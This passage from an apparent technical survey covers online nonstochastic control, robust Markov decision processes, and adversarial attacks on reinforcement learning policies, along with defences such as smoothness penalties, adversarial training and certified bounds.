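$$u_t = -Kx_t + \sum_{i=1}^{H} M^{[i]} w_{t-i}.$$

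The fixed gain $K$ keeps the system stable, and the matrices $M^{[i]}$ are the weights to learn. $H$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length, because $K$ makes the effect of old disturbances decay exponentially.

The controller updates its weights by online gradient descent. After each action, it receives the cost function for that step, computes what the cost would have been if it had used the current weights over the recent past, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this cost. If the weights exceed a set limit, it moves them back to the nearest permitted values. In the one-weight example with steady wind, the long-run cost is $1 + 2.618(1+m)^2$. With a step size of 0.05, ten updates move $m$ from 0 to about −0.95.

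The state is a linear function of the weights $M^{[i]}$, so a convex cost remains convex in them and has no false minimum where the learner could get stuck. Learning the gain itself may seem simpler, but under a gain $k$ a gust still has $(1-k)^i$ of its original effect $i$ steps later, which makes the cost a complicated function of $k$. In higher dimensions this cost is not convex, so gradient descent can run into trouble.

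Agarwal and colleagues proved that this algorithm's regret over $T$ steps, relative to the best fixed rule $u = -Kx$ in hindsight, is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on average regret per step halves when the run is four times as long.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires a linear system with known matrices $A$ and $B$ and a fully observed state. Each disturbance must stay below a known size $W$, and the regret bound grows with $W^2$. An adversary may choose the costs and change them at every step, but they must be convex and must not become steep too quickly. The controller must also have a strongly stable gain $K$ from the start, which means that without disturbances the state shrinks at a guaranteed exponential rate. The rules in the comparison class must also be strongly stable.

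In *Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control*, Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan (2020) later dropped the requirement to observe the full state. Their controller calculates what its sensors would have shown if it had never acted, and learns weights on those readings instead. For a known system, regret still grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and they showed that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors for general convex costs.

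*The Nonstochastic Control Problem* covers systems with unknown $A$ and $B$. For the first $T_0$ steps, the controller adds a random $+1$ or $-1$ to each of its actions and measures how later states vary with these signs. Ordinary least squares, which fits each new state to the previous state and action, can give wrong estimates because adversarial disturbances need not average out. The random signs avoid this problem as long as the adversary fixed the disturbances beforehand. An adversary that could observe the actions could choose disturbances that cancel their effects, so the actions would appear to do nothing.

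The regret in this case is of order $T^{2/3}$, which comes from dividing a run of $T$ steps between testing the system and exploiting what was learned. Testing for $T_0$ steps adds regret proportional to $T_0$. It leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{T_0}$ in the estimated dynamics, which adds about $T/\sqrt{T_0}$ to the regret over the rest of the run. The two amounts balance when $T_0 = T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 steps of testing in a run of a million.

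The initial stabilising controller matters most when the system is unknown, because an unstable system can drift far while the controller is still learning to steer it. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) cites a lower bound by Chen and Hazan that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions when an unknown system is controlled without an initial stabilising controller.

### Adversarial disturbances need not slow learning down

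*Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (Simchowitz, 2020) improved both rates for strongly convex costs, which curve upwards at least as sharply as some quadratic, as the car's cost of $x^2 + u^2$ does. When the dynamics are known, the regret grows only as a power of $\log T$. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) had already achieved a logarithmic rate, but only for fixed quadratic costs that the controller knows. When the dynamics are unknown, Simchowitz's rate is about $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible even if all the disturbances are independent Gaussian noise.

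With these costs, an error in the estimated dynamics does less harm, because the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error. After $T_0$ steps of testing, the remaining error adds only about $T/T_0$ to the cost of the rest of the run. Balancing this against the cost of testing gives $T_0 = \sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 steps in a run of a million. The algorithm also needs a more complex update than gradient descent, because the costs are strongly convex in the state and action but not necessarily in the weights.

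This result is surprising, but it describes how fast regret grows with $T$, not how large it is. The bound for unknown dynamics contains the factor $1/(1-\rho)^{10}$, where $\rho$ is the share of a disturbance's effect that remains after each step. If 90% remains, the factor is ten billion. The bound is then useless for any realistic run, although the algorithm may perform far better than the bound.

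### Which controller to compare with

Low regret means little if every rule in the comparison class is bad, but the offline optimum is too demanding a standard. In the coin-toss wind, a controller that cannot see the future has an average cost of at least 1.618, while the offline optimum's is 0.447. The gap stays at 1.17 or more per step, so regret against the offline optimum grows in proportion to $T$. Simchowitz cites a proof that regret can grow this way even without disturbances if an adversary chooses the costs.

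Researchers therefore look for classes that are demanding but still possible to compete with. Feedback rules $u = -Kx$ are a natural class when the best place for the system is zero. But suppose there is no wind and the cost is lowest when the car is 3 units to the right of the centre. Every stabilising rule in this class brings the car back to the centre, so even a controller with zero regret against the class may do badly.

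Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, compare the controller with the best steady state it could have held. A steady state counts if some stabilising rule $u = -Kx + v$, with a constant $v$ of limited size, would keep the undisturbed system there. Holding the car 3 units to the right is one example. Their earlier benchmark allowed only constant inputs, which excluded steady states that can be held only with feedback.

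Their algorithm picks the steady state that would have had the lowest past cost, after adding a small random term so that the target doesn't change abruptly with each new cost. It keeps the corresponding rule for a fixed number of steps before choosing again, because switching too quickly between rules can make a system unstable even if each rule is stable by itself. The expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem covers a system without disturbances, and Hebbar and colleagues add disturbances by separating the effect of the disturbances on the state from the effect of the controls. The costs must be fixed in advance, and each choice of target requires approximately solving a nonconvex problem. In some of their simulations, the method had a lower total cost than earlier methods with similar computation.

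*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) allows almost any comparison class for a known linear system, including neural networks. After each step, its algorithm calculates where each policy in the class would have taken the system under the disturbances that occurred. It takes a weighted average of these trajectories, giving more weight to policies with lower costs, and steers the real system towards the average. Its regret is at most the regret from choosing the weights plus the cost of steering the system to a new target each time the average changes.

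For $N$ policies, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ if their trajectories stay within a bounded distance of one another and the cost of moving between them is bounded. Comparing against a thousand policies instead of ten multiplies the bound by only about 1.7. With strongly convex costs, the bound depends on $\log N$ but not on the length of the run. Xu also proved that, under some further conditions, no algorithm can beat this approach by more than a factor that depends only on the system.

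The method can also work without a stabilising controller. In a network that moves a fixed total load between sites, no controller can bring the load to zero, so no stabilising controller exists. But the total is the same under every policy, so the algorithm only has to correct the differences in how the policies distribute it.

### An opponent who reacts

Researchers often call the regret in these theorems policy regret, because the comparison recalculates the states that another policy would have visited. But it evaluates every policy in the class on the disturbances that the real controller faced, even if that policy would have provoked different ones.

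Suppose an opponent pushes the car by $+1$ at every step until a correction is smaller than 1, then stops for good. A controller that steers by $-1$ at every step stays on the centre line at a cost of 1 per step, or 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The offline optimum for the recorded sequence of pushes would have had the same cost, so the controller's regret is zero.

The standard rule $u = -0.618x$ would have made the opponent stop after one push, because the car starts at the centre and the rule's first action is therefore 0. The car would then have returned to the centre at a total cost of 1.618. But the regret calculation tests this rule against all 1,000 recorded pushes, which gives a cost of about 3.6 per step, so it ranks the standard rule as the worse one even though it does better against this opponent.

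Some of the theorems apply to opponents who react. Simchowitz notes that his guarantee holds against these adaptive adversaries when the controller knows the dynamics, but his result for unknown dynamics requires disturbances fixed in advance. In the example, the guarantee is true but unhelpful, because it only means that nothing would have done better against those 1,000 pushes. Xu's method also replays the disturbances that actually occurred, so a larger comparison class does not solve the problem.

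A similar error can arise without an opponent. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* suggests that the disturbances can represent a system's deviations from linearity. If those deviations depend on the state, a different controller would have produced different deviations.

The H-infinity bound is somewhat more useful because it covers every sequence, including one that the opponent chooses in response to the car. With a gain of 1, the cost cannot exceed twice the energy that the opponent uses. But the bound does not show how much energy the opponent will use against a given controller. The controller that cancelled 1,000 pushes had a cost equal to their energy, which is half the limit. To find the better rule, the designer needs a model of how the opponent reacts.

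### Robust Markov decision processes

Most learned policies control systems that are not linear. For these, the usual worst-case framework is the robust Markov decision process, with its set of possible transition probabilities. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start from a nominal model $\hat p$, usually the training simulator, and allow every model within a certain distance of it:

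$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \left\{ p : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \epsilon \right\}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here $\epsilon$ limits the change in the dynamics and not the change in an observation. The value of a policy is then its value under the least favourable permitted model, which satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

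$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy, except that it takes the minimum over $p$. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the correct value, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$.

Suppose an action leads to a state of value 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a crash of value 0. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst permitted model raises the chance of a crash from 10% to about 26%, so the expected value falls from 0.90 to 0.74. Designing a policy for a certain crash would mean preparing for a model far outside the set. If the nominal model gives an event zero probability, so does every model in the set, however large $\epsilon$ is. Such a set therefore protects against known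 dangers that are more common than expected, but not against events that the simulator cannot produce.

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum over models for each state and action. This is valid only if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the worst model for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. Kim and Sreenath explain that this independence makes it possible to solve the problem one state at a time.

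A rectangular uncertainty set can also make the solution too cautious. Suppose a delivery route crosses two bridges, and the wind blows from either the north or the south all day. A north wind causes a ten-minute delay at the first bridge, and a south wind causes the same delay at the second, so the total delay is always ten minutes. A rectangular set treats the bridges separately, so its worst case combines a north wind at the first with a south wind at the second, for a total of twenty minutes. A robust planner using this set would choose a tunnel with a certain delay of fifteen minutes, even though the bridges are faster in either wind.

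Whether this caution is a mistake depends on the source of the uncertainty. Friction, mass and the day's wind each have one value that affects many states at once, but a rectangular set allows that value to vary independently from state to state, so the worst case it gives can be too pessimistic. A human adversary who can interfere at both bridges can choose each disturbance independently, so twenty minutes is then the correct worst case.

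### Training against an adversary

In large problems, nobody can compute the minimum exactly for every state. Pinto and colleagues replaced this computation with a second learning agent. In their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, one network controls a simulated robot and another applies forces to parts of its body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two networks, improving one while the other stays fixed.

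They tested the method on five simulated tasks and trained 50 policies per task. Without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy scored 7% higher than the best ordinary policy on a two-legged running robot and 8% higher on a walking robot. It scored about 1% lower on a swimming and a hopping robot, and both policies reached the maximum score on a balancing task. The benefit was larger when they changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground after training, because these changes hurt the ordinary policies much more than the adversarially trained ones. The adversary's behaviour was also easy to interpret. In the balancing task, the adversary pushed a tilting pole further in the direction it was already tilting, as the worst-case wind in the H-infinity game pushes the car further to the side it is already on.

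These results all come from simulation, and they depend on how strong the adversary is. If the adversary can't apply any force, training is the same as ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from succeeding.

The alternating procedure can also fail to converge, as the car example shows. Suppose the policy is $u = -0.618x + v$, with $v$ constant, and the adversary chooses a steady wind of $+1$ or $-1$. Against $+1$, the best choice is $v = -1$. The adversary then switches to $-1$, which raises the cost to 11.47 per step, and the policy responds with $v = +1$. If each side fully adapts to the other in turn, this cycle continues forever. Training never settles at the best worst-case choice, $v = 0$, which has a cost of 3.618 per step against either wind. Smaller updates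 would make the swings smaller, and averaging the past policies would give $v = 0$.

This example is simpler than a neural network, but related problems occur in practice. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that zero-sum adversarial training performed poorly on safety and efficiency in driving tests, probably because the adversary became too strong for the policy to recover. Averaging over past behaviour did not help by itself, but it worked when the adversary also received an additional reward, which meant the game was no longer zero-sum. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) attributes the general difficulty to the objective, which for deep networks is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other.

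More recent work on humanoid robots addresses the opposite problem, an attacker that is too weak. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), the attacker in a zero-sum game may stop improving, and the robot then learns to resist only that weak attacker. The paper gives its attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures such as falls, in addition to its incentive to reduce the robot's reward. A zero-sum game can therefore produce an attacker that is too strong or too weak, and both papers responded by changing the attacker's objective.

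Kim and Sreenath remove the opponent that generates disturbances. They use a mathematical identity that turns the minimum over all permitted models into a search for one number $\eta$:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_{\eta \ge 0} \left\{ -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big] - \frac{\epsilon}{\eta} \right\}.$$

The worst model makes bad outcomes more likely by multiplying the probability of each outcome by $e^{-\eta V}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the crash example, $\eta$ is about 1.14. A network predicts $\eta$ for each state, and the algorithm corrects the prediction to keep the model within the limit $\epsilon$. Keeping to this limit fixes the adversary's strength in advance, so that strength does not depend on which player learns faster.

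The method also trains in several simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. A second limit keeps these weights close to their starting values. Kim and Sreenath argue that earlier methods, which search through individual disturbances or models, can miss a worst case that lies between those tested. They report that their method outperformed other robust methods and handled dynamics outside the training range better.

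They also prove that a small error in $\eta$ has only a second-order effect on the calculated value. But the proof does not certify the trained policy, because the algorithm estimates $V$ with a neural network and the average from a limited number of sampled outcomes. A rare failure missing from those samples receives no extra weight, however harmful it would be.

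## How do learned policies behave when their observations are tampered with?

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) showed that image changes too small for a person to notice could make networks trained on Atari games play badly. Other attacks soon followed, including some that interfered at only a few moments or steered the network into a state the attacker had chosen.

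In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker alters what the policy observes but not the true state. It adds one thing to an ordinary Markov decision process: a set $B(s)$ of readings that an attacker may substitute when the true state is $s$. In most tests, $B(s)$ contains every reading that differs from $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. If $\hat s$ is the reading that the attacker picks, the value of a fixed policy under the worst possible attacker satisfies

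$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Tampering does not always do serious harm. In the lane-keeping example, an error of $\delta$ in a reading changes the standard rule's steering by $0.618\,\delta$, which adds $2.618\,(0.618\,\delta)^2 = \delta^2$ to the total cost. Without wind, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore add at most $\varepsilon^2$ per step, whatever pattern of false readings they choose. The damage is limited because the rule is a straight line with a modest slope. A neural network can be far steeper in some directions, and an attacker can search for them.

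### Three states and two actions

Tampered observations can make even a policy without a neural network fail badly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three states and two actions. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. The attacker reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The policy then takes the wrong action every time and earns no reward.

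For example, suppose the right action earns 1 and moves the agent to the next state in a cycle, the wrong action earns 0 and leaves the agent where it is, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose also that the attacker can report any state in place of any other. Without an attacker, the best policy earns 2 from every state. Under the worst attack, the values are as follows.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
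|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss ignores the reading, so the attacker cannot influence it. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Here, no deterministic policy matches the coin toss from every state. The attacker can always report a state that triggers the wrong action if the policy uses the reading at all, and a deterministic policy that ignores the reading gets stuck in some state.

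The example also shows why an optimal policy may not exist. A stationary Markovian policy uses only the current reading and does not change over time. Against this attacker, no such policy can earn more than 1.5 from state 2, and only "always action 1" earns that much. But "always action 1" earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 1, so no such policy is best from all three states. Without an attacker, a designer can choose the best action for each state separately. Here the attacker can make the states look alike, so a choice that helps in one state does harm in another.

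Memory can help. Every move in this version of the example is deterministic, so an agent that knew where it started and remembered its actions could work out its true state and ignore the readings.

### How much return an attacker can take

An attack can lower the return only by changing the policy's actions, so a limit on that change also limits the loss. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

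$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big].$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return without an attack, and $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ is the expected return under the worst attack. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If a false reading moves 1% of the probability from one action to another, the distance is 0.01. The average is over the states the policy visits without an attack.

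The 2020 paper gave a similar bound, but its proof left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. The correction matters little when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between $-1$ and $1$, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000. The constant is so large because the effective length of a run, $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps, enters twice. A wrong action can come at any of those steps, and it can lower the rewards for about 100 steps afterwards.

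Under these assumptions the total return lies between $-100$ and $100$, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the average change in action probabilities is below 0.01. For a policy that draws a continuous action from a normal distribution, this means the false reading could shift the mean by only about a fortieth of a standard deviation. A policy that has to react to its surroundings will rarely be that insensitive, so the bound is a poor guarantee for any particular policy, though it is a good reason to train smoother ones.

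### Smoothness penalties

The bound suggests a defence, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with their model. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for sensitivity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm runs the current policy and records the states it visits. For each state, it estimates how far tampering within the budget could move the action probabilities, either by searching for the most disruptive reading or by bounding each network layer's output over all permitted readings at once. It then adjusts the network to lower both the usual loss and this estimate, and repeats. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence because total variation is hard to compute for most distributions. For a bell curve with a fixed spread,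 the divergence is half the square of the shift in the average action, where the shift is measured in standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty in ten environments with three standard learning algorithms and report much better performance under attack. In several environments the policy also did better without an attacker. But the penalty discourages useful sensitivity as much as harmful sensitivity. The coin-toss policy in the three-state example is perfectly smooth but loses half the ordinary return.

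The weight $\lambda$ sets this trade-off, and researchers usually choose it by trying several values. Andam and colleagues let the algorithm adjust it during training. The designer sets a tolerance, the share of the return that the policy may lose under attack, and $\lambda$ rises when the estimated loss exceeds it and falls otherwise. Of the tolerances they tried, 20% gave the most consistent results. A stricter tolerance did not always make the policy safer, as one version of the method scored 4,680 under attack with a 20% tolerance but only 888 with 10%.

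### Worst-case values

A policy can also learn to avoid situations where one false reading would be disastrous. Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a narrow ledge for a reward of 10 or along a wide path for a reward of 8. An ordinary value function gives the ledge a higher value. But if a false reading on the ledge could make the robot step off, it should take the wide path.

WocaR-RL, one of the methods that Andam and colleagues compare, learns a second value function for this purpose:

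$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')\Big].$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted reading could trigger in state $s'$. The algorithm finds this set from limits on the network's output, learns each action's value assuming the worst action in the set always follows, and then shifts the policy towards actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. It uses data from ordinary runs, without simulating attacks. A related method, Radial, instead changes the training objective. It gives better-than-average actions the lowest probability that an attacker could force on them and worse-than-average actions the highest, then trains the policy to do well with those probabilities.

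### Training against a learned attacker

A more direct way to protect a policy is to attack it during training. Early versions added altered game images to the training data, with limited success. In Pong, where scores run from $-21$ to $21$, one such method raised the score under attack from $-21$ to $-5$. Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments this kind of training either made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

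One reason is that the attacks used in training were weak. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed how to find stronger ones. If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's "action" is the false reading $\hat s$, the reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows

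$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train an attacker. The algorithm needs to run the victim many times but does not need the victim's weights. An earlier attack had brought two simulated walking robots almost to a halt, cutting their reward to less than a tenth of normal, whereas the learned attacker made them go backwards.

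The defence trains the attacker and the policy in turn, as robust adversarial reinforcement learning does. The policy's problem is harder than the attacker's because, against a fixed attacker, the policy has only a partial view of the true state. Past readings and actions therefore carry useful information, as in the three-state example. Zhang and colleagues found that a network with memory could be more robust than one without. They also computed the optimal policy exactly, without a neural network, on a small grid with a target and several traps. An attacker who could shift the reported position by one square made that policy walk into a trap repeatedly, so the failure did not come from a neural network. Memory was essential in this case, and a planning program found a policy that copes with the same attacker by using its history.

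In tests on four simulated robots, training against an attacker did better than smoothness penalties in a few cases, and combining the two did best. The methods address different weaknesses, since a penalty makes the network's output change less when its input changes slightly, while the training can teach the policy to leave more room for error.

The strength of the attacks during training also matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. In an open field, an attacker can distort nearly everything and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same distortion makes crossing impossible, so the agent learns nothing from the attempt. Their method adapts the strength of the attack to the situation. An attack is permitted only if

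$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where each $Q$ is the best return still achievable under that condition. If the agent could earn 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, then $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that it can still earn at least 68. In practice, a neural network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the algorithm uses this estimate to choose the strength at each step.

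Schott and colleagues took a trained policy for a simulated running robot and trained it against attacks for another 30 million steps. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust at that strength but much less so at others. Training against random strengths gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than either at every strength tested. The result is promising, but it comes from one task with three training runs per setting. The main comparison also tests each policy with the kind of attack it was trained against, which is an easy test for an adversarially trained policy.

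### Testing a defence with attackers trained against it

A failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is safe, because a better attacker might have succeeded. An attack designed for one policy may exploit a weakness that another policy lacks, so a defence can look strong only because nobody has looked for its particular weaknesses. The evaluation therefore needs attackers trained against the defended policy.

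Andam and colleagues ran the largest such test described here. For each defence on each of three simulated robots, they trained 2,328 attackers from three families of attack, each with different settings. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Each attacker then played 1,000 episodes. Testing one defence on one robot took about 1,382 hours of processor time, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000 hours. The table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any of the three families of attack.

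| Defence | Running robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case values | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Both | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Penalty with self-adjusting weight | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial and penalty, self-adjusting weight | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

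Worst-case value training had the best or nearly the best ordinary return of these defences on the running and walking robots, but almost no return under attack. With a smoothness penalty added, it kept more than 90% of its return under attack on both robots. Andam and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the penalty helps. Their bound on the loss for worst-case value training includes the smoothness penalty as a second term, so training without the penalty controls only part of the loss.

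The self-adjusting weight often helped but made two results worse. On the hopping robot, the penalty did slightly better with a fixed weight, and on the running robot, Radial did better without the new method. No defence protected the hopping robot well. Even the best one lost 43% of its return, which was already lower than most others'.

The choice of attacker also affects the conclusion. One further method scored 3,108 on the walking robot against one family of attackers and 1,603 against another, so testing with only the first family would have almost doubled the reported score. The study includes no undefended policy, and for each method it reports only the trained policy that held up best under attack. Scores also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of around 2,000 for some policies on the walking robot.

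### When the attacker wants an accident

All of these tests measure lost reward, but an attacker may care more about causing an accident. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on policies that had learned to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. The cost counts the steps on which a simulated car or drone breaks a rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary. The attacker had 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator for the same task, but could not inspect the policy or try out false readings on it in advance.

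This was enough to make the policies behave unsafely. At the largest budgets, the average number of unsafe steps in a run of up to 300 rose from about 1 to 125 in one car task and from 0 to 256 in one drone task. In a separate driving simulator, unsafe steps rose from 0.01 to 11.9 per run, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. An operator who monitored only the reward would probably not have noticed the change. Keeping a policy's own recordings secret would not help much, because recordings of other safe policies for the same task worked about equally well for the attack.

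Fan and colleagues then attacked policies that other researchers had trained with various defences. The table shows unsafe steps per run at a budget of 0.1.

| Training of the policy | Car on a circle | Drone on a circle | Drone in a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| With attacks or random noise (three versions) | 65.1 to 71.9 | 29.1 to 46.7 | 108.2 to 259.2 |
| With a smoothness penalty (up to three versions) | 0.8 to 56.1 | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 28.6 |

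Policies trained with attacks or noise resisted random noise well. In the car task, noise caused them between 0.1 and 15 unsafe steps, compared with 48 for the ordinary policy. Against the real attack, they did only somewhat better than the ordinary policy in the car task and much worse in the corridor. Testing them only with noise would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about how well they resist attacks.

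The smoothness penalty reduced the damage in every case, though by very different amounts. It also made the policies less useful, lowering the reward without an attack in the corridor from 1,137 to 553. The table leaves out one penalised policy in the corridor because it earned almost nothing even without an attack. The best result, 0.8 unsafe steps in the car task, rose to 7.5 when the attacker had access to the policy's weights. There was only one trained policy for each defence and task, so the differences between versions of a defence may be partly luck.

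In another car task, some policies had learned a simpler precaution that worked, which was to drive a little more slowly. They earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster policy. At attack budgets up to 0.1 they had no unsafe steps, even against an attacker who knew their weights. At 0.2 they had 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy. A margin for error protects the car when the network's steering or throttle is somewhat wrong, but a large enough attack exceeds that margin.

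### Are small changes a realistic threat?

Critics object that the threat model is artificial. Few people could alter every reading from a sensor at every step. Someone with that much access might also see no reason to keep the changes small.

The strongest physical test so far leaves this doubt in place. Fan and colleagues' attack forced a small wheeled robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 attempts, usually within about 100 steps. But they assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot's software. The attack changed the robot's measured speed and turning rate, along with the numbers that a neural network had computed from the camera image. They did not try to attack the camera itself.

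Worst-case tests make ordinary sensor error look far more dangerous than it is. Random changes within the same $\varepsilon$ never drove the robot off the track in five attempts, and they left its rate of safety violations about the same as without an attack. As defenders of the small-change model point out, a policy that survives the worst change within $\varepsilon$ will also survive sensor error of that size. But a designer worried only about noise should test with noise, and might reasonably refuse to give up half the reward for protection against an attacker they will never face. The small-change model suits systems in which someone could alter readings between the sensor and the controller, and a detector would catch larger changes.

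Many natural changes are also larger than the threat model allows. Knocking a camera slightly askew, for example, can change nearly every pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, although a person would still understand the image. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that policies with ordinary training could be more robust to such changes than adversarially trained ones. This does not contradict the results above, because a policy that is stable within a small budget may behave in any way outside it. Schott and colleagues similarly found that policies trained at one attack strength did poorly at others. But it is misleading to call an adversarially trained policy simply "robust", because its resistance to rotation, glare or blur has to be tested separately.

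### Certified bounds

A policy may withstand every attack it is tested against and still do worse against an untested one. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no attack within the budget can push performance below a stated level.

A single action is the easiest thing to certify. Suppose a network estimates the value of braking at 10 and of accelerating at 7. If no permitted reading can change either estimate by more than 1, braking is still valued at 9 or more and accelerating at 8 or less, so the attacker cannot change the decision. If the estimates can change by 2, accelerating could be valued higher, so the action cannot be certified. A certificate for one action does not cover a whole run, though, because a single changed action at another step can lead to states where nothing is guaranteed.

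Certificates for a whole run usually rely on smoothing. The controller adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each reading before the policy uses it. An attacker who shifts the reading by $\varepsilon$ then only moves the centre of a cloud of noisy readings, and the old and new clouds overlap. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the fact that the total variation distance between the two clouds is at most

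$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\varepsilon = \sigma$, this is 0.38, so the shift can lower the probability of any outcome by at most 38 percentage points. A spacecraft that lands safely in 95% of noisy runs would still land safely in at least 57% of them after an attack on one reading. A sharper calculation for Gaussian noise raises this figure to 74%.

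Li and colleagues extend such certificates to people who dislike risk. Instead of the average return $X$, they certify the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[X], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which subtracts a charge for variability. With $\beta = -0.4$, a policy with an average return of 10 and a variance of 4 scores about 9.2, so a policy that always returns 9.5 is better. To find the certificate, the algorithm simulates many runs without an attacker. It then calculates the lowest score that any distribution of runs within the permitted distance could have, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. The result is a valid lower bound with a probability of at least 99%.

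They computed these bounds for a simulated moon lander, the cart-pole task and a model of a machine that wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than risk-neutral ones, especially with large budgets, and this held even when the certificate was for the average return. On the moon lander, more risk aversion helped only up to a point, as the bounds improved when the training value of $\beta$ went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ but fell at $-0.8$.

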